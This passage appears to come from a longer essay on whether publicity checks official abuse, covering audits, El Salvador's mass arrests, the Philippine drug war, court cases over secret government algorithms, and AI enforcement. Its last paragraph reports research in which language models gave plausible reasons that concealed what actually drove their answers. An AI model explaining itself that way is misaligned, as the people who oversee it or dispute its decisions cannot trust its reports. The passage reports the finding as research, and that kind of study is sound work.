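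An experiment could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of prosecution. Auditors would inspect every village in the study and read their findings aloud in a randomly chosen half. For half the villages in each group, they would send the findings to a prosecutor who had to act on them. Officials would know the arrangement before construction began. Engineers would measure the missing money without knowing which group a village was in.

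About 600 villages, the number in Olken's study, should be enough to detect an effect of either punishment as large as the one he found. Researchers would need about four times as many, or 2,400, to learn with the same precision whether each punishment works better when combined with the other. The Indonesian programme funded projects in some 15,000 villages a year, so a study of that size would be feasible. It should also run for several years because, as Olken warns, village officials who deal repeatedly with the same auditors may learn how to bribe them.

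## What if the public approves of the abuse?

An auditor who reads her findings aloud in a village expects the village to mind. But if she has found that the police beat thieves until they confess, some villages will cheer. Exposure punishes only what the audience condemns, and if the audience admires the abuse, exposure can encourage it. Suppose exposure also brings an official a reward R, such as votes from people who like what he did. Lindstedt and Naurin's condition for corruption, B > p × C, then becomes

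B > p × (C − R)

If the reward R is larger than the cost C, abuse becomes more attractive to an official as the chance p that he has to answer for it rises. For example, a mayor who would lose 2,000 votes but gain 5,000 if the town heard about the beatings would want the town to hear about them.

People fail to object for several reasons, and different facts might change their minds.

| Why people do not object | Example | What might change their minds |
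|---|---|---|
| They want the result | Mass arrests that end gang extortion | Evidence that a milder policy would work as well |
| They despise the victims | Killings of drug suspects | Evidence that the victims were innocent |
| Their own party did it | A governor who ignores hostile judges | Criticism from inside the party |
| Officials advertise harshness to win support | Videos of humiliated prisoners | Probably not the facts, which are already out |

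One policy can involve all four. President Trump's announcement of the first boat strike, with a video, fits at least the last.

### Mass arrests in El Salvador

In March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of emergency and renewed it month after month. Police could arrest people without telling them why and hold them for 15 days before they saw a judge. By the end of 2025 the government had detained about 90,000 people, roughly 1.5% of the population, and human rights groups had counted more than 400 deaths in custody. In November 2024 President Nayib Bukele said that the authorities had released 8,000 innocent people, nearly one in ten of those arrested by then.

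El Salvador's government published films of prisoners with shaved heads, bent double in rows. A CID Gallup poll in April 2022 found that about nine in ten Salvadorans supported the security measures. President Bukele won re-election in 2024 with almost 85% of the vote, although the constitution seemed to forbid a second consecutive term.

Bentham blamed the public's bad verdicts largely on delusion, but many of these voters probably understood the trade-off. Officially recorded murders fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. The count leaves out prison deaths and people the police killed, and murders had been falling since 2015, but the gangs did lose control of most neighbourhoods. If 8,000 innocent people out of six million went to prison, an average resident's risk was about one in 750. A shopkeeper who had paid a gang every week for years could know that figure and still support the arrests,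 especially if the police rarely came to his street.

Polls may overstate this support, since about six in ten Salvadorans told a university pollster in 2025 that people who criticised the government were likely to suffer for it. But the 2024 election was held by secret ballot, and its result was about as lopsided as the polls.

### The Philippine drug war

Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising to kill criminals. Police reported about 6,200 deaths in anti-drug operations during his six years in office, while rights groups put the number as high as 30,000 (Human Rights Watch's *Philippines*, a statement on the tenth anniversary of the anti-drug campaign). At the height of the killings, police released photographs of bodies in the streets almost daily (Inquisitr's *Rodrigo Duterte, 81, goes on trial at International Criminal Court* (2026)).

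In September 2016, the pollster Social Weather Stations interviewed 1,200 adults face to face (Rappler, 2016). *Duterte's drug war 'excellent' but most Pinoys want suspects alive* (Billones, 2016) reports that 84% were satisfied with Duterte's anti-drug campaign and 8% were dissatisfied. In June 2019, after thousands of deaths, 82% were satisfied and 12% were dissatisfied, according to Manila Shimbun. In a press release from the Senate of the Philippines, one senator called 88% support a "crystal-clear mandate" but also asked for more transparency in police operations.

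Yet GMA News reported that 71% of respondents in the 2016 survey said it was "very important" that police take suspects alive, and another 23% called it somewhat important. A year later, GMA News' *SWS* (2017) reported that 76% said "very important". Most Filipinos therefore supported the campaign without supporting the killing, at least in principle. Some may have believed the usual police account, that the suspect had fired first. Others gave the campaign credit for its results. In 2019 the most common reason people gave for being satisfied was that there were fewer drug suspects.

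Fear could also have shaped the answers. *A National Nightmare* (Senate of the Philippines, 2017), a press release by a critic of the campaign, cites a survey in which 73% of respondents worried that they or someone they knew would become a victim of such killings. But *‘Duterte popularity inflated, drug war support genuine’* (Cariaso, 2026) reports on a University of the Philippines study that found Duterte's personal popularity was largely inflated while support for the drug war was real.

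Calling a dead man a drug dealer removes much of the public's sympathy before anyone has checked the claim. In Interaksyon's *Cardinal* (2026), a Catholic cardinal says that many of the victims had no connection to drug dealing. In August 2017, police near Manila shot and killed Kian delos Santos, a 17-year-old, and said he had fired at them, but security cameras had recorded officers dragging him away. Duterte's net satisfaction rating, the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied, fell from +66 in June to +48 in September. In October he took the police off the campaign. By December his rating had recovered to +58, and he brought them back. Other events may have contributed to the drop, but it suggests that even an approving public can react to evidence that a victim was innocent.

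### Excusing one's own side

Some people condemn an abuse until their own party commits it. Graham and Svolik (2020) measured this in *Democracy in America?* by surveying 1,691 American voters in 2018. Each voter made 16 choices between two invented candidates, whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from his party should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The vast majority of respondents had correctly rated such positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance does not explain their choices.

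On average, taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's vote share by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. But many of the hypothetical contests were unlike real ones, with two candidates from the same party or a Republican to the left of the Democrat. In the realistic contests, the loss was only 3.5 points. When the undemocratic candidate belonged to the respondent's own party, support fell from 63.1% to 54.8%, which means the candidate lost about 13% of his supporters.

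When a voter switches sides, one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, so a loss of 3.5 points cuts a lead by about seven points. In 2016, only about 5% of winners in the US House of Representatives had a lead that small. Most of the others could have broken one of these rules openly and kept their seats.

Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters and candidates have positions on a scale from left to right. A voter's dislike of a candidate grows with the square of the distance between them, multiplied by α, the weight she gives to policy. If the candidate breaks a democratic rule, she dislikes him by a further amount δ. Voters near the midpoint between the candidates will reject whichever one breaks the rule. The width of this group on the scale is

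δ / (α × distance between the candidates)

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and δ/α is 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the group is two points wide, or a fifth of the electorate if voters are spread evenly. If the candidates move to 2 and 8, the group shrinks to two-thirds of a point, or about 7% of voters, even though nobody cares less about democracy than before.

A 2017 election in Montana fits the model. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by absentee ballot. Graham and Svolik compared absentee and election-day votes in 87 precincts and estimated that Gianforte lost 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault. Voters in moderate precincts punished him, but those in strongly Republican precincts did not, and he won by six points.

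Other researchers disagree about how far partisans will go. *Is the American Public Really Turning Away from Democracy?* describes the findings as mixed and contradictory. Studies that use invented candidates also leave out things that could matter in a real campaign, such as a respected member of the offender's party denouncing him.

### Condemning a mayor and voting for him

Voters can also condemn misconduct sincerely and still re-elect the culprit. Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019), in *Norms versus Action*, worked with the state auditors of Pernambuco, Brazil, before the 2016 local elections. They interviewed 3,200 voters in 47 municipalities and gave a randomly chosen group of them a flier saying whether the auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. After the election, respondents showed how they had voted by putting a copy of the ballot in an envelope.

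Learning that auditors had rejected their own mayor's accounts had almost no effect on how people voted. But interviewers also described an imaginary mayor, under whom the city had prospered, to similar voters who had not received this news. His support was 44 percentage points lower when the description said that auditors had rejected his accounts. Among people who had learned that their own mayor's accounts were rejected and voted for him anyway, 83% said that such mayors should not be allowed to run.

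Boas and colleagues think voters cared more about jobs and health care, and that many were firmly for or against local political families. The offences may also have seemed minor. Auditors mostly rejected accounts for faults such as overspending on salaries or failing to fund pensions, and the flier did not say what the mayor had done.

This was one of six coordinated trials, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, that gave voters information about their politicians within two months of an election. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled about 24,000 responses from the trials. Bad news changed support for the incumbent by an estimated +0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −2.8 to +3.5. The trials were large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points.

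That is good evidence that fliers, videos and text messages sent to individuals don't have large effects. It gives little reason to think voters approve of bad government, because the campaigns did not even change what people thought of politicians' honesty or effort. Wider publicity may have larger effects. Boas and colleagues note that politicians accused of corruption did worse in earlier studies of election results, at least when the media covered the scandal. This could happen even if few voters changed their minds, because a scandal may drive away donors or attract a stronger challenger. De Figueiredo (2025), in *Corruption and the Voter's Decision*, suggests that court rulings against candidates also matter, and that low-income voters respond to them more than richer voters do.

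### Ida B. Wells in Britain

A person who cannot persuade her neighbours can look for another audience. In 1892 a mob in Memphis, Tennessee, lynched three black men connected with a successful grocery. One was a friend of the journalist Ida B. Wells, who then investigated lynching across the South. While she was away, another mob wrecked her newspaper's office. Lynching was already public, since crowds came to watch and newspapers reported it, often with approval.

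Defenders of lynching said that it punished rape. Ida B. Wells showed that mobs had accused only about a third of their victims of rape, using figures from the white-owned *Chicago Tribune* so that nobody could accuse her of inventing them. White Americans mostly ignored her, so she toured Britain in 1893 and 1894. British opinion mattered in the South because British mills bought Southern cotton and Southern cities wanted British investment. Prominent sympathisers formed an anti-lynching committee in London, and Southern governors complained about foreign interference.

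When a mob killed six black men near Memphis in September 1894, the city's newspapers and merchants condemned it and raised money for the families. Prosecutors charged several white men, though no jury convicted them. Memphis had tolerated the murders of 1892, and concern for the city's reputation abroad is a likely reason for the change. The effect on the South as a whole is harder to find. The Tuskegee Institute counted 161 black victims of lynching in 1892 and 106 in 1900, with large swings in between. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

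### Duterte in court

Publicity also creates records that a court can use after public opinion or power has shifted. On 30 November 2026 Duterte went on trial at the International Criminal Court and denied three charges of crimes against humanity (AFP, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). The deputy prosecutor said Duterte had been "clear and unapologetic" about his aim of neutralising alleged criminals, including through murder (Gavilan, *ICC deputy prosecutor*, 2026). Prosecutors often struggle to prove a leader's intent, but a leader who advertises his harshness gives them some of the evidence.

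Exposure may have prevented some killings at the time. Apacible (2026), in *Drug War Killings Dropped Amid Probes and Public Scrutiny, ICC Expert Reveals*, reports the political scientist Sol Iglesias's evidence on killings linked to a death squad in Davao, the city where Duterte was mayor for more than 20 years. These killings fell during periods of scrutiny, including investigations by the United Nations and the Philippine human rights commission. Davao's voters kept re-electing Duterte, so the killers probably feared the investigators more than the voters. They might also have hidden more bodies during the investigations.

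The trial required political luck as well as evidence. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., let police put Duterte on a plane to The Hague in March 2025, after the two families had fallen out. Two months later, while Duterte was in custody, Davao elected him mayor again. In *‘He's coming home’*, Chua (2026) analysed 544 fact checks from the 20 months before the trial and found that the same false stories kept returning, such as the claim that the court had thrown out the case. In a September 2026 poll, only 44% of Filipinos were confident that the trial would be fair (DWIZ News' *44% ng mga Pilipino, kumpiyansang magiging patas ang paglilitis ng ICC*).

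Philippine courts have convicted nine police officers in connection with five killings since 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026), published a week before the trial, says the authorities have failed to investigate the killings since Duterte's transfer. Independent monitors counted 1,273 drug-related killings in Marcos's first four years, far fewer than under Duterte, but the remaining killings may be easier to miss. Police used to raid homes openly, often in uniform. Community monitors say police now come in civilian clothes, without shouting, and one told Human Rights Watch that "it's like it's done in secret".

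### Naming and shaming

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton tested the effect of public criticism more widely, across 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She compared criticism by Amnesty International, the United Nations and Western news magazines with each government's later conduct. Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killing and torture, and some increased them. One explanation is that a ruler may not control his police. Another is that a ruler pressed by foreigners into holding an election may use violence to win it.

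Critics tend to target the worst governments, which would probably behave badly afterwards even if criticism helped a little. Hafner-Burton allowed for earlier abuses, but statistics cannot entirely remove this problem. Amanda Murdie and David Davis reported better results in 2012. They found that criticism helped more if human rights groups were also active inside the country, or if other governments and organisations joined in.

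Their finding fits Memphis, where local merchants risked losing British customers. Victims have less reason for hope when their government needs nothing from its critics. Foreign criticism can even help a leader who tells voters that outsiders are insulting their country.

### Protecting people who lack votes

The innocent man in a Salvadoran prison needs a right that he can enforce even while most of his neighbours don't sympathise with him, such as a prompt hearing before a judge who can free him. The widow of a drug suspect needs a prosecutor whom the mayor cannot dismiss, and protection if she testifies. Publicity can support these rights by bringing evidence to the court and revealing when officials disobey it. South Africa's Natives Land Act shows that publicity without such rights can fail an unpopular or voteless group.

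But courts also depend on public support. In May 2021 Bukele's party removed El Salvador's constitutional judges on the new legislature's first day, and voters later rewarded it. Still, in Graham and Svolik's experiment, candidates lost 14 points for wanting to ignore court rulings and 16 for wanting to prosecute journalists, compared with 10 for wanting to ban protests. People may be more willing to defend a court than the unpopular minority it protects, though party loyalty weakens this defence too.

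### Testing whether exposure changes minds

Researchers could test whether exposure can reduce public support for an abuse by studying a popular policy of mass arrests. They would publicise the stories of innocent prisoners in some randomly chosen towns, only the number of wrongful arrests in others, and nothing in the rest. They could also vary whether the facts came from an opponent of the government or a known supporter. Soon afterwards and again a year later, they would ask residents what they believed about the arrests and whether they approved. If residents came to believe that many prisoners were innocent but approved as much as before, more disclosure of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

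Frightened people may lie to an interviewer, so researchers need a way to hide individual answers. In a list experiment, half the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I support the mass arrests". If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60% support the arrests, and nobody has revealed a personal view. But this method can need more than ten times as many respondents as a direct question to reach the same precision.

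The researchers should also record how many people the police arrest and how soon judges see them, because opinion could change without affecting the prisoners. Such a study could be dangerous where it is most needed. In 2025 Salvadoran police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer for the human rights group Cristosal, and the group then moved its work abroad.

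## Can the public understand government algorithms?

Even supporters of the mass arrests in El Salvador understand what it means to jail the wrong man, but errors in software are harder to recognise. In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who gets a government discount on electricity bills. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag. An applicant who gets a red flag isn't given a reason, so she can't tell whether she earns too much, somebody mistyped her details or the program misapplies the law.

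People who ask for "algorithmic transparency" may want very different things from the agency:

| What the agency discloses | What outsiders learn | Usual objections |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses the system | There is something to ask about | Offenders will become more careful |
| The purpose and the data | What the system decides, and from which records | Offenders will falsify those records |
| Error rates | How often it is wrong, and about whom | People will misread the figures |
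| The code | How it turns data into a result | Trade secrets, hackers, and code that few people can read |
| The reasons in one case | Why this applicant failed | Cost, and tips for cheats |

Publishing a system's rules helps cheats if they can easily change what the system measures. If a tax office audits everyone who claims more than 10% of their income as expenses, it has good reason to hide the threshold, because cheats would claim 9.9%. A pension office that checks whether applicants are 65 has no such reason, because applicants can't change their age. Even the tax office could usually disclose that it uses software and publish how often the software wrongly flags honest people.

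Trade secrets matter to a company whose rivals could copy its formula, but an agency chooses its supplier and can insist on disclosure before signing the contract.

Whether anyone can understand the code depends on the type of system. BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the statute. A system that learns from past cases may store what it has learned in millions of numbers, and reading them explains very little. Outsiders can still test such a system if the agency lets them run it, for example by entering pairs of invented applicants who differ only in nationality.

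### Secret scores in court

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from several agencies and flagged people for investigation. The law that authorised SyRI was public, but the government would not disclose the risk model. In February 2020 The Hague District Court found that the law violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the judges were not persuaded that the model had to stay secret, and the secrecy made it nearly impossible for suspects to challenge an investigation. The government did not appeal. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case.

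American courts have disagreed about similar secrecy. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after citing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the program's maker treated its method as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the court found no violation because the judge had relied on other, independent factors.

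The justices did require warnings in future reports. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) lists two of them: some studies had examined whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minorities as high-risk, and nobody had yet tested the tool in Wisconsin. These warnings give a judge reason to doubt a score, but he cannot correct it without knowing how much too high it may be.

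The best-known of those studies came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had no access to the formula. It compared the scores of thousands of people in one Florida county with their later arrests. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, as an invented example shows:

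| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 60 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 45 (75% of those rated) | 15 (75% of those rated) |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 15 of 40 (38%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |

A high-risk rating is correct 75% of the time in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is six times as likely to receive one as a harmless person in the other group. An agency that publishes only the 75% figure hides this difference, so the public needs the underlying counts.

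The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with software that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. According to Courthouse News, the district aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS, the company that supplied the software, would not show its algorithms even to the district, so nobody there could tell whether an error had lowered a teacher's score.

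The teachers' union sued in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, and the case reached Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge who had complained about forgotten surveillance orders. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), he accepted that SAS had understandable reasons for secrecy, but let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He suggested stopping the district from using secret scores for such serious decisions, a remedy that would leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

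The courts differed partly because the score seemed to matter less in Wisconsin. Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence, whereas a bad score could get a Houston teacher fired. But a judge who has read "high risk" may not know how much it influenced him. The Houston approach is safer because it doesn't depend on a judge's guess about the score's influence.

### Source code for a watchdog

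The Spanish group Civio, which monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, but the ministry refused. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification and test results, but not the code. In 2019 Civio reported that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, including some widows. In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), Civio notes that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, and blames a complicated application process and a lack of information as well as the software.

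Two lower courts sided with the ministry. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes the official report the courts accepted, according to which attackers who saw the code could access tax records or use government computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Spain's Supreme Court overturned these rulings in September 2025. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the judges accepted that disclosing code makes a program's weaknesses more dangerous. But they reasoned that this is true of any program, so if it justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain public code. Independent experts may also find weaknesses that officials have missed, and Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 tracing app. The state owned the copyright in BOSCO but had written the program to serve the public, not to sell it. The judges suggested that a confidentiality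 agreement could limit any misuse.

They also ruled that a description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether the program follows the law. Their reasoning suits software that translates a statute into instructions, but it would apply less well to a fraud model whose rules nobody wrote down.

Civio won the case, but its *Management Report 2025* says that the government had still not supplied the code at the end of the year, and that the group planned to keep trying to enforce the ruling in 2026.

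### Reasons for the person affected

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a different kind of disclosure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the credit agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ordered a proper explanation in 2019, but the agency provided no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the order decided that the agency had already done enough.

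The European judges held that EU data protection law entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". Handing over a complex formula or describing every step does not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one.

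If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not let trade secrets defeat such requests as a rule. The regulator or court oversees the company on the customer's behalf, which offers some protection against false explanations, since a customer can't tell whether a simple, plausible reason is the real one.

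The Spanish judges thought a description was insufficient without code, and the European judges thought the same of a formula without an explanation. These positions are compatible because Civio wanted to check the program for everyone, while the Austrian customer wanted to contest one decision. The widow with a red flag could use both a reason that she can answer and an expert with access to the code, who can find out whether thousands of other people have received the same wrong reason.

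### Robodebt

People could understand the error in Australia's Robodebt scheme without seeing any code. From 2015 the government compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with employers' figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the employers' figures often covered a whole year. If a recipient did not explain a difference between their reported earnings and the employer's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the period it covered, according to a passage from the official inquiry that barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces.

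Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims 500 dollars a fortnight for the second half. Under a simplified rule, she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars a fortnight. She earns nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But averaging credits her with 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year:

(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 dollars overpaid per fortnight

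450 × 13 = 5,850 dollars of false debt

*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the inquiry, points out that the method assumed earnings were stable all year. Students were especially likely to suffer because the academic year does not match the tax year.

The government planned to apply the scheme to more than 850,000 cases and collect over 1 billion Australian dollars, according to LSJ, a legal journal. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for an official inquiry, estimates that officials raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Officials pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost 752 million dollars, or roughly 2,000 dollars each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims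 higher, at more than 500,000.

In 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow officials to raise debts by averaging income, but the public did not see the advice. Recipients and welfare groups found the error again once the demands arrived. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government kept averaging income until November 2019.

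The usual remedies failed for different reasons. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that numerous rulings rejected averaging. But the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal against them, though an appeal would have led to a public ruling. Recipients who won no longer had to pay, but officials kept sending the same demand to others. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the departments withheld important information about the legal advice.

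A court case stopped the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, a recipient with a false debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The next year it settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay victims another 475 million dollars.

### Which disclosures led to correction

| Case | What the people affected or their allies had | What changed |
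|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The law, but not the risk model | A court ended the scheme |
| Loomis | His score, but not the formula | Later reports carried warnings |
| Houston | Scores that teachers could not verify | The district gave up dismissals based on them |
| BOSCO | A specification and test results | Civio exposed errors and won a right to the code |
| Austrian credit score | A misleading explanation | The EU's highest court confirmed a right to a real one |
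| Robodebt | Debt demands and their own payslips | A lawsuit ended averaging |

Nobody in these cases corrected an error by reading source code. The most useful facts concerned individual decisions, because people could compare them with what they already knew, such as their own wages or the legal conditions for a discount. But the facts led to change mainly when a court could act on them. In Houston and The Hague, judges did not need to know what was wrong with each system, because they treated the secrecy itself as a legal problem.

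These six disputes are not a representative sample of government software. They became well known because somebody noticed a problem and could sue, and errors that only code would reveal are less likely to reach court. Robodebt's victims could compare the government's figures with what they knew they had earned, but someone whom a fraud model selects for inspection has no similar way to check his risk score. A mathematical proof that officials applied one rule to everyone would not have helped Robodebt's victims either, because officials could have applied the faulty rule, income averaging, to everyone.

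### Public registers

Some governments publish lists of the systems they use. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are meant to describe what a tool does, who is responsible for it and what data it uses. Central government departments have had to follow the standard since 2024, with exemptions for reasons such as security. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, years after the standard first appeared.

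The US government has a much longer list. Since a 2020 executive order, federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI every year, and they reported more than 1,700 for 2024. Intelligence agencies are exempt. An entry may cover a tool that sorts emails or one that helps decide whom to detain, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much power the software has. Agencies also write their own entries, and a reader can't easily tell what they have left out.

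The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a public database of high-risk systems, but the entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and national authorities can see. The public therefore can't look up the systems with the most coercive power. Hiding a detection threshold might be reasonable, but hiding the whole entry also hides the system's purpose and the name of the body using it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027.

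### Software in immigration enforcement

A register can add to what the public learns from leaks, as it did with Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Agents point a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. The public learned of the app in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. The Department of Homeland Security listed it in an inventory published in January 2026, about eight months after agents began using it. The entry named the supplier and classed the app as high-impact. It also showed that ICE had started using the app before finishing an assessment of its effects, which government guidance required first.

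The inventory was late, but it gave critics an official admission they could cite. It could not show how an agent on the street treats a match. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE had told Congress that it considered a match "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate showing US citizenship. In an Oregon case, an official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman. People who are wrongly matched need a chance to show their documents to someone who is allowed to accept them, and publishing the app's code would not provide that.

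Britain has had a similar dispute over software that recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the software after a long struggle over freedom-of-information requests. The documents showed that officials had to give a written explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted one. A busy official therefore had a reason to agree with the software. This requirement may matter more than anything in the code, and testing the software alone would not have revealed it.

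### Seeing and knowing

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people often treat seeing inside a system as if it were the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limits of the ideal of transparency. For example, an agency can bury an important fact under thousands of pages, or change its system after outsiders have examined it. Disclosure can also leave each person to discover and fight a problem alone. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of software, staff, rules and institutions instead of only the inside of the program.

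Robodebt partly supports Ananny and Crawford, because the government carried on after the method became widely known. But the critics in that case understood the system and lacked the power to stop it, which is another of Ananny and Crawford's ten limits. Their broader approach would have directed attention to the unpublished tribunal rulings and the hidden legal advice. It is also demanding, because outsiders would need access to offices and staff as well as software, and it leaves open who must give them that access.

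In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power over others must have the authority to use it and must follow proper procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that these standards are met. Officials who use software to govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the part the software plays. They owe this explanation to the whole community, not only to the people their decisions harm.

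Lazar's argument explains why answering each Robodebt victim privately would not have been enough, because even people who never claimed benefits had a stake in whether the government was collecting debts lawfully. The argument also gives groups like Civio a clear role, since a community can judge a program through members who have the time and skill to examine it, much as Bentham expected a small committee to read the accounts.

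The duty requires the government to give up some accuracy when nobody can explain the most accurate system. Suppose an opaque model catches 90 of every 100 frauds and a readable one catches 80, with equally few false accusations. If the government chooses the readable model, it lets ten more frauds succeed so that it can justify its decisions. That may be too great a loss if the model only chooses which shipping containers to open, since an inspector looks inside before anyone is penalized. The loss is easier to justify if someone could lose a home or a job because of the model's output, since that person needs a reason she can dispute.

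## Can publicity check AI enforcers?

An AI enforcer is an AI system with official authority to detect breaches of rules, or to decide or carry out the response. Most of those in use today only detect, so a person may still discover their mistakes, as when a customs inspector opens a container and finds that the software was wrong to pick it. London's Metropolitan Police point cameras at passers-by, and software compares their faces with a watch list and alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop anyone. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, had ten false alerts and made over 900 arrests. Critics can examine these figures, but they don't show whether the people on the watch list belonged there. A system that also decided and acted could freeze someone's bank account before any official knew about the case.

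The most ambitious idea of this kind would cover the whole world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argues that a general defence against technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and among billions of people a few would do so. He leaves open whether any such technology is possible.

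The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell describes one form this surveillance might take. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions, and AI would monitor the pictures at "freedom centers". Bostrom told Cherwell that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general defence would require. People could not do the watching themselves, because eight billion wearers would produce 192 billion hours of film a day, enough to occupy 24 billion people working eight-hour shifts. The AI would always be watching, so it would not need the blinds that Bentham's inspector used to make prisoners think he was always looking.

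The people running such a system could not always give their reasons. In Bostrom's story, the government bans research in nuclear physics but cannot say why, because the explanation would help people build the bomb. Physicists shut out of their field try to guess the reason, and some guess right. A legislature could openly approve a general rule that officials may suppress any discovery that lets one person destroy a city, but outsiders could not tell whether a particular ban protected a city or a chemical company that a minister favoured. Bostrom is mainly concerned with acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, so most of the public might welcome the cameras, but the same cameras could identify everyone who attends an opposition meeting.

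### Ten million decisions a day

Pessimists about publicity begin with the volume. Suppose a national system makes ten million decisions a day to fine people, freeze their accounts or stop them travelling, and a person needs five minutes to read the record of one decision. Reading them all would take

10,000,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 833,000 hours a day

or about 104,000 people working eight hours each. England and Wales have fewer than 150,000 police officers.

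Checking a random sample takes fewer people but finds few abuses. If one decision in a million is a grave abuse, the system produces ten a day, and reviewers would have to check about three million decisions for a 95% chance of seeing even one. That would take 86 people, working every day, a year. They could expect to see three of that year's 3,650 abuses.

Speed makes mistakes harder to contain. If an engineer installs a faulty update at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, the system will have made about 26 million decisions by then. A newspaper could still expose the fault, but only after many people had missed a flight or a rent payment.

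The reasons a system gives may also be false. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then often chose (A) on new questions where it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Models that reason at length before answering showed the same fault in later tests, though less often. A traveller who disputes the reason given for a ban may therefore be disputing something that had no effect on the decision.

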